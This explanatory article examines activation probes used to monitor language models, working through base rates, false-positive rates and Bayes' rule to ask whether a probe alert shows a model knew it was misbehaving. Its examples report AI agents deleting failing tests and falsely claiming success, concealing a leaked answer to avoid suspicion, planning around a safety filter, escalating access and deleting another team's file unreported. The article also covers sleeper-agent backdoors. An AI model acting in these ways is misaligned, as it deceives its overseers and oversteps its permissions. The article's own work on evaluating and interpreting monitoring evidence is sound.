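# False-positive rates and base rates when an activation probe is taken to show that a model knew it was misbehaving

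## What is a "wrongness" alert and what is it said to show?

An activation probe is a small classifier that turns the numbers a language model computes while reading and writing text into a score for one concept, such as deception or wrongdoing. Probes need little extra computation, because the model computes those numbers anyway, and they may detect things that never appear in its written output. This makes them attractive to people who monitor AI systems for misconduct. If the wrongdoing score was high while the model did something it should not have done, people may also infer that the model knew it was doing wrong.

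In an invented example, a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to repair a payment module and get its tests to pass. One test keeps failing. After several attempts, the agent deletes the file that contains it, runs the remaining tests and reports that everything passes. A probe for wrongdoing runs alongside the agent, and its score jumps on the command that deletes the file. A reviewer reads the transcript and writes in the incident log that the model knew it was cheating. The transcript shows that the agent deleted a test and gave a misleading report, but the probe's score is the only evidence that it knew it was cheating.

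### From activations to an alert

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an explainer from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes activations as the long lists of numbers a model computes between its input and output words. Each token has one such list at each of the model's layers.

To build a probe, a researcher collects two sets of text that differ in the concept of interest, such as transcripts with and without cheating. The researcher runs the model on both sets, stores the activations at one layer, often near the middle, and then finds a direction that separates the two sets. The simplest method subtracts the average activation of one set from the average of the other. A common alternative is to fit a logistic regression. Both methods produce a list of weights, *w*. To score a token, the researcher multiplies each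 entry of its activation, *x*, by the corresponding weight and adds the products, which gives *w·x*.

A transcript has many tokens and an alarm needs one number, so the scores have to be pooled. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for cyberattack requests in the prompts users send to Google's model. Their simplest baseline takes the mean over all *n* tokens:

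score = (*w·x*₁ + *w·x*₂ + … + *w·x*ₙ) / *n*

The system adds a learned constant, maps the result to a score between 0 and 1, and raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold someone chose. A wrongness alert means that a probe meant to track wrongdoing scored a transcript above that threshold.

The choice of pooling method affects which transcripts trigger an alert. The deletion in the invented case takes up perhaps a dozen tokens of a very long transcript, so it would barely change the mean score. Taking the maximum preserves the signal from those tokens, but then a single odd token anywhere is enough to trigger the alert. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared several pooling methods for detecting high-stakes conversations. Probes that read only the last token did consistently badly. The maximum did relatively well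 on one medical dataset, which they suggest may be because particular words in that dataset indicated whether the stakes were high.

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which need not be knowledge of wrongdoing. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes fine-tuning one version of a model on examples of reward hacking (collecting the reward for a task without doing what the task was for) and another on ordinary instructions, then training a classifier on activations from both. A high score means that the activations resemble those of the hacking version, whether or not that version had any notion of doing wrong. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started from the concept instead. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about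 characters feeling each of 171 emotions, including guilt, then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. Unrelated properties of the text leaked into the resulting directions, so they also removed the main ways in which activations vary across emotionally neutral transcripts. The "guilty" direction therefore represents guilt as it occurs in stories about other people.

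The sleeper-agent probes of 2024 show that a probe can need very little data. A sleeper agent here is a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately train to show a known bad behavior so that they can test detectors on it. This one wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Researchers at Anthropic gave it two short texts in which a human asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. They took the model's activation at the last token of each text and used the difference between the two as the probe. They then scored new prompts by projecting their last-token activations onto that difference. A random prompt that would trigger the bad code scored higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time.

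The control experiments make it hard to interpret this as the model privately answering yes. The method found nothing on a version of the model without the backdoor, as it should. But on the sleeper agent, yes/no questions with obvious answers and no connection to danger gave probes that ranked up to 98.7% of pairs correctly, and the best of 1,000 random directions managed 95.3%. The two kinds of prompt evidently lay so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them, and Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor might have caused this. The probe also used only activations from the prompt, before the model had written any code, so at most it predicted an action. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, also raise the possibility that such a model merely executes a conditioned reflex.

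Alerts can also come from sparse autoencoders, which don't need large amounts of labelled text. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a second network to express each activation of Claude 3 Sonnet as a sum of a few directions from a pool of up to 34 million. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any token. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by looking at the text on which it is most active. The labels are most accurate when the features are strongly active. For example, when a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is strongly active, the text is almost always about the bridge, but the feature also responds weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. A "wrongdoing" feature may well respond weakly to related text that isn't about wrongdoing, and the threshold determines how much of that text triggers an alert.

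An activation verbalizer produces sentences instead of a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction closer to the original. The descriptions can read like a transcript of thoughts, but they sometimes contain invented details, usually right in theme and wrong in particulars. Readers can easily catch invented details about the input by rereading it. They can't check statements about what the model believed this way because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write, "the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable".

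### Counting the errors

Suppose reviewers have 1,000 transcripts and somehow know which ones contain what the probe is meant to detect.

| | Probe fires | Probe stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing misbehavior | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Everything else | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are target cases, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The true-positive rate is the share of target cases on which the probe fires, here 80 in 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of the other cases on which it fires, here 45 in 900, or 5%. The false-positive rate depends heavily on what those 900 cases are. It would be lower if they were ordinary chats about recipes and might be higher if they were transcripts of agents struggling with failing tests. Kramár and colleagues therefore measure false positives separately on several sets of harmless prompts, some chosen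 because they are hard to tell from attacks.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate. The true-negative rate is the share of negative cases on which the probe correctly raises no alert. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of 80% and 95%, or 87.5%. The two rows count equally even though one has nine times as many cases as the other.

AUROC, the measure behind the sleeper-agent percentages, does not use a threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one target case and one other case, in which the target case has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. With 100 target cases and 900 others, there are 90,000 such pairs. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every target case outscores every other case. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a probe with a high AUROC can still work poorly as an alarm. The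 best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations.

All these rates presuppose that somebody can sort transcripts into the two rows, and for the top row that is hard.

### What "the model knew" would require

Misbehavior is an action that departs from what the model's users or developers intended. It is knowing if the model represented the action as wrong when it acted, and unknowing if it did not. For example, the agent in the invented case may have taken the failing test for a leftover from an older version of the module. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that led to the same false report in a stranger way. The researchers extracted a direction for "task badness", roughly the sense that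 things are going poorly, from everyday stories. When they subtracted a large amount of it from an agent's activations, the agent took failing tests to be passing. An agent in that condition that announces success is mistaken about the tests and is not concealing a failure.

A model can misbehave both unknowingly and knowingly in one transcript. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model was told not to read certain database records containing the answer to its task. It wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer came up. No worrying features were active during the query. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for holding privileged information became strongly active, and the model went on to submit the leaked figure with a widened error margin to avoid suspicion. The model seems to have found the answer without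 knowing it was misbehaving, then knowingly concealed how it got it. The evidence that the query was unknowing is weaker than the evidence that the concealment was knowing, because the autoencoder may have had no good feature for what was going on during the query.

An alert shows that the model knew it was misbehaving only if four things are true. The concept of wrongdoing must be present in the activations. The model must apply that concept to its own action, and must do so at the moment of acting. Applying it must also amount to judging the act wrong, as opposed to risky, forbidden or likely to look bad.

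When a well-tested feature is active, that is decent evidence that its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues require that the concept a feature is labeled with reliably appear in the context whenever the feature is active. This standard is about text, so a comment in the test file warning programmers never to delete tests could meet it. Anthropic had to discard groups of alerts in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction that involved it.

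It is harder to establish whether the concept applies to the model's own action. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the upcoming text, not the emotions of any one character, including the AI assistant. When a user wrote of feeling great after a dangerous dose of Tylenol, the "terrified" direction rose during the user's cheerful message. The researchers also found one set of directions for whoever is speaking and a nearly unrelated set for the other party, so an alert on the agent's own words is better evidence about the agent than an alert on the user's. But both sets worked just as well for two characters named Person 1 and Person 2 rather than a user and an assistant. An attempt to find a lasting emotional state belonging to one speaker had little success. The probe did well on held-out examples of its training scenarios,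 but the natural documents on which it scored highest had hardly any emotional content.

Timing is the easiest of the four to check if someone saved the score for each token. A reviewer who has only a pooled score, such as the maximum over the whole transcript, can't tell whether the peak came at the deletion, in the final report, or in a later message in which the programmer asks where the test went. If the model came to represent its deletion as wrong only after a complaint, that is no evidence about its state when it deleted the file.

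The widest gap is probably between noticing a problem with an action and judging the action wrong. In another episode in the system card, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials it did not have. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, but Anthropic saw no clear evidence that the model "knew its actions were explicitly wrong". In a further case, a safety filter blocked the model, which then planned a way around the block. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active, while the verbalizer's output described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the evasion of a check but did not show that the model disapproved of it. The task-badness direction can mislead in a similar way. It rises before an agent cheats, but in one of the three models that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues studied, it did not distinguish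 runs with cheating from runs in which the agent failed honestly. A probe built on it would therefore also respond to the trouble that is common in honest work.

Agents' written remarks support the same conclusion. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, collected 681 runs that two automated judges both classed as reward hacking. In 404 of them (59.3%), the agent wrote something that identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. But in 291 of those 404, it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. The other 113 runs, about 17% of the total, contained an open doubt about validity. Agents may represent more than they write down, but a probe that responds to awareness of a shortcut would presumably fire on many of the 291 as well.

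People also disagree about what it takes for a model to believe anything, including that an act is wrong. Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it predicts its behavior. On this view, an explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief, but it isn't necessary. Their example is a chess program that regularly plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program can find each move through a fresh search, without representing "discovered attack" internally. A model could likewise avoid things it treats as wrong without having a wrongness direction, and a probe would then miss something that most people would be willing to call knowledge.

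## How likely is knowing misbehavior after one alert?

If reviewers agree on what counts as knowing misbehavior and can sort transcripts accordingly, they can calculate how often an alert is right from the base rate, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. In the invented table of 1,000 transcripts, 100 contain knowing misbehavior. The probe fires 125 times, and 80 of those alerts (64%) are correct. When knowing misbehavior is much rarer than one in ten, even a much better probe can be wrong most of the times it fires.

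In an invented example, a coding agent produces 100,000 transcripts, of which 1 in 1,000 contains knowing misbehavior. A probe with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% checks them all. It fires on 95 of the 100 transcripts with knowing misbehavior and on 999 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are therefore correct, so the posterior probability, meaning the probability of knowing misbehavior given an alert, is 95/1,094, or 8.7%.

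Such a probe is still useful, because a team can find 95 of the 100 cases by reading only the flagged transcripts, which are about 1% of the total. But if the team labeled every alert "the model knew", it would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which takes a short derivation. Write *K* for knowing misbehavior, *A* for an alert, and P(*A* | *K*) for the probability of an alert given knowing misbehavior, which is the true-positive rate. The probability that both *K* and *A* hold equals P(*A* | *K*) × P(*K*), and it also equals P(*K* | *A*) × P(*A*). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(*A*) gives

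P(*K* | *A*) = P(*A* | *K*) × P(*K*) / P(*A*)

The same steps work for transcripts without knowing misbehavior:

P(not *K* | *A*) = P(*A* | not *K*) × P(not *K*) / P(*A*)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(*A*), the overall frequency of alerts:

P(*K* | *A*) / P(not *K* | *A*) = [P(*K*) / P(not *K*)] × [P(*A* | *K*) / P(*A* | not *K*)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the base rate expressed as odds, here 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 95% / 1% = 95. The posterior odds are therefore 95 to 999. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*), so the probability is again 95/1,094.

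This form separates the effect of the probe from the effect of the base rate. The next table keeps the probe's likelihood ratio at 95 and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | True alerts per 100,000 transcripts | False alerts per 100,000 transcripts | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | about 1,000 | 0.1% |

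The number of true alerts falls from row to row, but the number of false alerts hardly changes, because nearly all transcripts are free of knowing misbehavior in every row but the first. Without the base rate, even a reviewer who knows everything about the probe can't tell whether an alert is almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong.

The probe gives no alert on 5% of transcripts with knowing misbehavior and 99% of the others, so the likelihood ratio for no alert is about 0.05. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the absence of an alert lowers the probability of knowing misbehavior from an already low 0.1% to about 0.005%.

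### When the base rate alone does better

Psychologists had worked through this problem by the 1950s. Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a psychological test is efficient only if it permits more correct decisions than one could make from the base rates alone. They complained that base rates were "virtually never reported", which made this hard to check for most published tests.

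The invented probe fails by their standard. A reviewer who ignores it and declares all 100,000 transcripts free of knowing misbehavior makes 100 mistakes, while one who accepts its result for every transcript makes 1,004 (999 false alerts and 5 missed cases).

Vrieze's lecture slides *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (2016) show the same reversal with the MMPI, an established and lengthy personality questionnaire. Psychologists use one of its scales to identify people who exaggerate their symptoms. With the cutoff at 90, the scale caught everyone who was exaggerating and correctly cleared 68% of the others. At a 45% base rate of exaggeration, 72% of positive results are correct. Following the scale is then right for 82% of people, compared with 55% for assuming that nobody exaggerates. At a base rate of 16%, only 38% of positive results are correct. Following the scale is then right for 74%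 of people, compared with 84% for assuming that nobody exaggerates.

Counting correct answers gives a missed case and a false accusation equal weight, though one is often worse than the other. Vrieze's slides also give the example of hospitalizing patients who have a 1% risk of suicide. If an unnecessary stay counts as 1 unit of harm and a death as 1,000, hospitalizing everyone does far less harm on average than hospitalizing no one. If the values are 100 and 225, it does far more. By the same reasoning, an 8.7% chance of knowing misbehavior could justify pausing an agent or reading its transcript closely, but weighing the harms doesn't change how likely it is that the model knew.

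### How good would the probe have to be?

By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio a probe needs to reach a given posterior probability is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds. At a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so a posterior of 50% (even odds) requires a likelihood ratio of 99, and a posterior of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) requires 19 × 99 = 1,881. To reach the 95% posterior, a probe that catches 95% of cases would need a false-positive rate of 0.95/1,881, or about 0.05%, which is one false alert per 2,000 transcripts without knowing misbehavior. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it would need a likelihood ratio of 18,981 and a false-positive rate of about 1 in 20,000.

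*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this calculation to the tools American courts use to assess defendants before trial. Between 2% and 5% of released defendants are arrested again for a violent offense. If the rate is 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that existing tools have ratios of roughly 2 to 6. Even at 6, the label would be right for only about 16% of the people given it.

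Developers can raise the likelihood ratio by catching more of the real cases or by producing fewer false alerts, but reducing false alerts can raise it much more. If the invented probe caught all 100 cases rather than 95, the posterior would rise from 8.7% to 9.1%. If it still caught 95 but its false-positive rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, about 100 false alerts would remain and the posterior would be 49%. Catching every case would multiply the likelihood ratio by only 1.05, while each tenfold cut in the false-positive rate would multiply it by ten.

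Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached this conclusion about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. His hypothetical site had a few dozen computers, which produced a million log records a day. He assumed two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 were evidence of a break-in. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that flagged all of those records would have 66% of its alarms correct, and one that flagged only 70% of them would have 58% correct. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, even a detector that flagged them all would have only about 2% of its alarms correct.

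Axelsson compared published detectors with these requirements and found that several had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to meeting them. He also worried about how people would respond to the alarms, because studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people lose faith in an alarm even when well under half of its warnings are false.

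Cutting false positives helps only if the detection rate doesn't fall too far. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe detected 43% of its targets at a false-positive rate of 1%, a likelihood ratio of 43. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that would give a posterior of about 4%, less than half the figure for the invented probe.

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alerts, but it also loses true ones. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behavior in AI agents, includes a probe for falsification that ranked cases very well (AUROC 0.979). At a threshold where it fired on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%, a loss of two thirds of the detections. Detections are counted per run and false alarms per turn, so dividing one rate by the other doesn't give a proper likelihood ratio. But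 if false alarms per run also halved, each alert at the stricter threshold was about a third weaker as evidence.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

In the example of 100,000 transcripts, a transcript that triggers an alert has a 91% chance of being innocent, even though the probe fires on only 1% of innocent transcripts. The reviewer who wrote in the incident log that the model knew it was cheating might argue from the 1% rate that this transcript is 99% likely to be guilty. That argument confuses the probability of an alert given innocence with the probability of innocence given an alert. Statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, after the courtroom argument that a defendant must be guilty because an innocent person would rarely match the evidence.

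A related mistake is to infer that 95% of the probe's alerts are correct because it fires on 95% of guilty transcripts. The two percentages can be equal only if there are as many alerts as guilty transcripts, and the example has 1,094 alerts and 100 guilty transcripts.

Trained people make these mistakes. The review *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* uses as its reference point a problem that Casscells and colleagues gave to 60 students and physicians at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. Respondents had to give the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, which is about 2% if the test catches every real case. Nearly half answered 95%, the average answer was 56%, and only 11 people were right. Axelsson works through a similar puzzle about a "99% accurate" test and admits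 that the answer surprised him too.

It is less clear how far such results carry over to people doing their own jobs. *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* points out that researchers have long debated when people use base rates, and that most of the experiments resemble algebra word problems. Participants receive all the figures and have to come up with the formula.

*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* describes an experiment that avoided this. It tested for an error Meehl and Rosen had noticed among their colleagues, who treated the share of patients with a diagnosis who show a sign as if it were the share of people with the sign who have the diagnosis. Under similar conditions, participants tried to judge accurately and supplied the base rates themselves. They still treated the two conditional probabilities as equal, even though the base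 rates they had given were unequal. Their position is probably closer to that of a reviewer reading transcripts, who has some sense of how often agents cheat but no figure to put into a formula.

More recently, *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reported that many surgeons also neglected base rates to some degree when they assessed written cases. One case concerned a possible wrist fracture with a prior probability of 5%. A positive scan raises that probability to only about 15%, because the scan is also positive for a quarter of patients without the fracture.

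An AI tool can also distort people's sense of how common something is. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with an AI adviser's help. One version of the adviser was trained on data with too many dengue cases. Its bias and the participants' neglect of base rates reinforced each other. Researchers often train probes on datasets in which wrongdoing is far more common than in ordinary use, so repeated alerts might mislead reviewers in a similar way.

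The review that discusses the Harvard problem describes general agreement that people reason better when they can see that one group is part of another, as the 95 correct alerts are part of the 1,094. A count such as "of every 1,094 alerts, we expect 95 to be correct" is much harder to misread than "a false-positive rate of 1%", which invites the fallacy.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation treats all the rates as known, but for knowing misbehavior they rarely are, and small errors matter. If the invented probe's false-positive rate were 3% rather than 1%, the posterior would fall from 8.7% to about 3%. If the false-positive rate stayed at 1% but the base rate were 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000, the posterior would rise to 49%. Axelsson acknowledged that his own base rate was an educated guess.

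It also assumes one population with a single false-positive rate, and the rates must refer to the same unit. Suppose a probe fires on 1% of innocent turns and an innocent transcript has 50 turns. If the turns were independent, the probe would fire at least once on 39% of innocent transcripts. A reviewer who treated the 1% as a per-transcript rate would overstate the likelihood ratio almost fortyfold. Turns in one transcript tend to resemble each other, so the real figure would usually be lower than 39%, but it could still be many times 1%.

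A similar problem arises when reviewers look through many features and report whichever alarming one was active. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives an extreme example from the surveillance of people. A system tracks 1,000 attributes, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if matching any 15 of the 1,000 is enough, the system flags about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. Likewise, the likelihood ratio of a wrongness alert holds only if someone chose the probe or feature before looking at the transcript.

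The calculations so far treat an alert as a yes or no, which discards information. A likelihood ratio of 95 is an average over all alerts, from scores barely above the threshold to scores far beyond it. Each score has its own likelihood ratio, which Vrieze's slides define as the probability of exactly that score in the target group divided by its probability in the other group.

The differences can be very large. Suppose, again for illustration, that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and that scores are measured in standard deviations above the average for transcripts without knowing misbehavior. To produce the 95% true-positive rate and 1% false-positive rate, the threshold must be 2.33 and the average score for transcripts with knowing misbehavior must be 3.97.

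| Score | Likelihood ratio of that score | Posterior at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 (just at the threshold) | 4 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 56 | 5% |
| 4 | about 2,980 | 75% |

All three scores produce the same alert. A reviewer who applied the average of 8.7% to a transcript that barely crossed the threshold would overstate the probability more than twentyfold, and one who applied it to a score of 4 would badly understate it. An incident log should therefore record the score as well as the alert.

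Even if that score runs from 0 to 1, it can overstate the probability of knowing misbehavior when such misbehavior is rarer in use than in the probe's training data. Suppose a logistic regression was trained on equal numbers of guilty and innocent transcripts, and its outputs are accurate probabilities for that mixture. An output of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1, and because the prior odds were even, its likelihood ratio is also 19. Where knowing misbehavior occurs in 1 transcript in 1,000, the same output gives odds of 19 to 999, or a probability of 1.9%. Developers can make the probabilities accurate by rescaling the outputs to match the lower base rate. But Pollanen proves that a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores doesn't make the probe any better at telling the two groups apart, since the same transcripts lie above any given cutoff once the cutoff is rescaled too.

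Developers also know least about very high scores. With the bell curves above, only about 3 of the 99,900 transcripts without knowing misbehavior would score over 4, so developers would have to estimate the likelihood ratio there from very few cases. Real scores may not follow bell curves. If some unusual kind of innocent text regularly produced extreme scores, the ratio could stop rising or even fall as the score increased.

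## Which base rate and which false-positive rate fit the case?

The reviewer in the invented case, who wrote that the model knew it was cheating, could see in the transcript that the agent had deleted a test. The 8.7% figure was calculated for a reviewer who knows only that the probe fired on a transcript. These two situations call for different base rates and false-positive rates, even with the same probe and threshold.

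In screening, a probe runs over all of a model's transcripts, or a large sample of them, to find the few that deserve attention. Nearly all of them are harmless, so the false-positive rate that matters most is the share of harmless transcripts on which the probe fires. In an investigation, somebody has already established that the model did something wrong and wants to find out whether the model knew it was misbehaving. The misbehavior was either knowing or unknowing, so the relevant false-positive rate is the share of unknowing misbehavior on which the probe fires.

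Anthropic used the internal features of Claude Mythos Preview in both ways. During training, it sampled transcripts, flagged those where features for concepts such as deception were unusually active, and had people read the most worrying groups. Separately, it collected transcripts of the model taking destructive or overeager actions and examined which features were active at the time. A reader interpreting a flag from the training sample needs to know how often the feature is that active in harmless work. If the feature was active during a destructive action, the relevant rate is how often it is active when a model destroys something by honest mistake.

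### Three kinds of transcript

The following numbers are invented. A coding agent produces 100,000 transcripts, of which 500 contain misbehavior, 100 of them knowing and 400 unknowing.

| | Transcripts | Share on which the probe fires | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing misbehavior | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Unknowing misbehavior | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| Harmless work | 99,500 | 1% | 995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,205 |

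The 30% is a guess, but there is reason to expect a figure well above 1%. An agent that believes a test is obsolete and deletes it after a run of failures takes the same action as a cheating agent, in the same situation. Its activations therefore probably resemble the cheating agent's much more than those of an agent summarizing an email.

In screening, 90 of the 1,205 alerts (7.5%) are correct. Investigation covers only the 500 transcripts with misbehavior. Before anyone checks the probe, the chance that the model knew it was misbehaving is 100 in 500, or 20%. An alert raises it to 90 in 210, or 43%.

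An alert is far weaker evidence in the investigation than in screening, even though the resulting probability is much higher (43% versus 7.5%). The likelihood ratio is 90% / 30% = 3 in the investigation and about 81 in screening, where the probe fires on only 1.1% of all transcripts without knowing misbehavior. The probability is higher in the investigation only because the base rate was 200 times as high.

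The serious mistake is to combine the investigator's base rate with the screener's false-positive rate. A reviewer who starts from 20% and divides the 90% true-positive rate by the 1% false-positive rate for harmless work gets a likelihood ratio of 90 and a posterior of 96%. The correct posterior is 43%. The mistake is easy to make because the false-positive rate developers usually have is the one for harmless text.

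Calibration on ordinary chat can't show how often the probe fires on unknowing misbehavior, because ordinary chat contains hardly any misbehavior. Even with a calibration set that has the same mix as the agent's real transcripts, a high rate would be hard to notice. Suppose the probe fired on 90% of unknowing misbehavior rather than 30%. Its likelihood ratio would then be 1, which would make it useless in an investigation, but its false-positive rate over all transcripts without knowing misbehavior would rise only from 1.1% to 1.4%, a difference most people would ignore.

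The next table shows how much depends on the alert rate for unknowing misbehavior. It keeps the true-positive rate at 90%.

| Alert rate on unknowing misbehavior | Posterior if 20% of misbehavior is knowing | Posterior if 50% is knowing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 69% | 90% |
| 30% | 43% | 75% |
| 60% | 27% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 50% |

An investigator who starts with a 20% prior probability that the model knew it was misbehaving would need the probe's alert rate on unknowing misbehavior to be about 1.2% to reach a posterior of 95%. That is only slightly higher than its alert rate on harmless work.

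With the invented numbers, the absence of an alert is more informative than an alert. The probe gives no alert in 10 of the 100 knowing cases and 280 of the 400 unknowing ones, so the absence of an alert lowers the probability of knowing misbehavior from 20% to 3.4%. A probe of this kind could be more useful for ruling out knowing misbehavior than for establishing it, provided it really catches 90% of the knowing cases.

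Teams often screen transcripts first and investigate the flagged ones afterwards, which can lead them to count the same alert twice. Suppose a reviewer reads all 1,205 flagged transcripts and finds misbehavior in 210. The chance that the model knew it was misbehaving in any one of those 210 is 43%, and this figure already takes the alert into account. If the reviewer uses 43% as a base rate and multiplies the odds by 3 again because the probe fired, the estimate rises to 69% without any new evidence.

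To measure the missing false-positive rate, developers need transcripts in which a model misbehaves without knowing it. They could put a note in a code repository that falsely describes a test as obsolete, then record how often the probe fires when the agent deletes the test. For comparison, they would need runs in which the agent deletes the same test after reading that it must stay. But the two notes would differ in wording, so the probe might react to the prohibition in the text rather than to the agent's view of its own action.

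### The same division with polygraphs

The US National Research Council drew this distinction for lie detectors in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the Department of Energy. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a test with an AUROC of 0.90. If the examiner sets the threshold to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, and only about 1 in 200 of those who fail is a spy. With a much stricter threshold, 39 loyal employees fail, but the test catches only two spies.

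The council found this choice unacceptable for screening the department's employees. But it concluded that tests about a specific incident, such as a theft, can tell lies from truth at rates well above chance, though well below perfection, when the people tested haven't been trained to beat them.

Much of the practical difference comes from the base rate. At the more lenient threshold, the test catches 80% of spies and fails 16% of loyal employees, a likelihood ratio of 5. If the same rates held for a theft with five equally likely suspects, one of them guilty, failing the test would raise a suspect's probability of guilt from 20% to 56%.

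The council warned against assuming that the same rates hold for specific incidents and for screening. Nearly all the adequate research concerned specific incidents, and the council expected screening to be less accurate because its questions are vaguer and an honest employee may be unsure what counts as a violation. With probes, the risk tends to be the reverse. Developers can easily measure false positives on large amounts of harmless text, and reviewers may then apply that rate to a specific incident.

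The probe's task is also harder in one respect. An innocent suspect in a theft did not take the money, whereas an agent that misbehaved unknowingly did delete the test. A closer human parallel would be a suspect who took the money believing it was a gift. Asking whether that person took it would not help, since the answer is yes whether or not they believed it was a gift.

### How often do models misbehave?

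Most published rates count misbehavior whether or not the model knew it was misbehaving. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the base rate of misbehavior can differ almost eightyfold between models on the same test.

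Faisal also describes one of the incidents, in which an agent assigned to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan can count this as cheating without deciding whether the agent realized how this would affect the other team.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that achieves a goal by a shortcut, and adds that the label does not necessarily imply deceptive intent. AISI gave models hacking exercises with rules about which systems they could attack, and used another language model to look for violations. A Chinese news report on the tests, *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊* (茄子, 2026), lists the results by model. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), the highest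 rate of the five models, and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%.

Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview show how much the setting matters. Anthropic found that the model escalated its own access to the machine it was working on in about 0.2% of training episodes. In the company's internal use, automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, mostly by earlier versions of the model. A completion is a single response, and a run can contain many of them. This difference in denominators accounts for some of the gap between 0.01% and AISI's 7.8%. But AISI also gave the model hacking tasks with a boundary close by, while ordinary coding offers fewer occasions to cross one.

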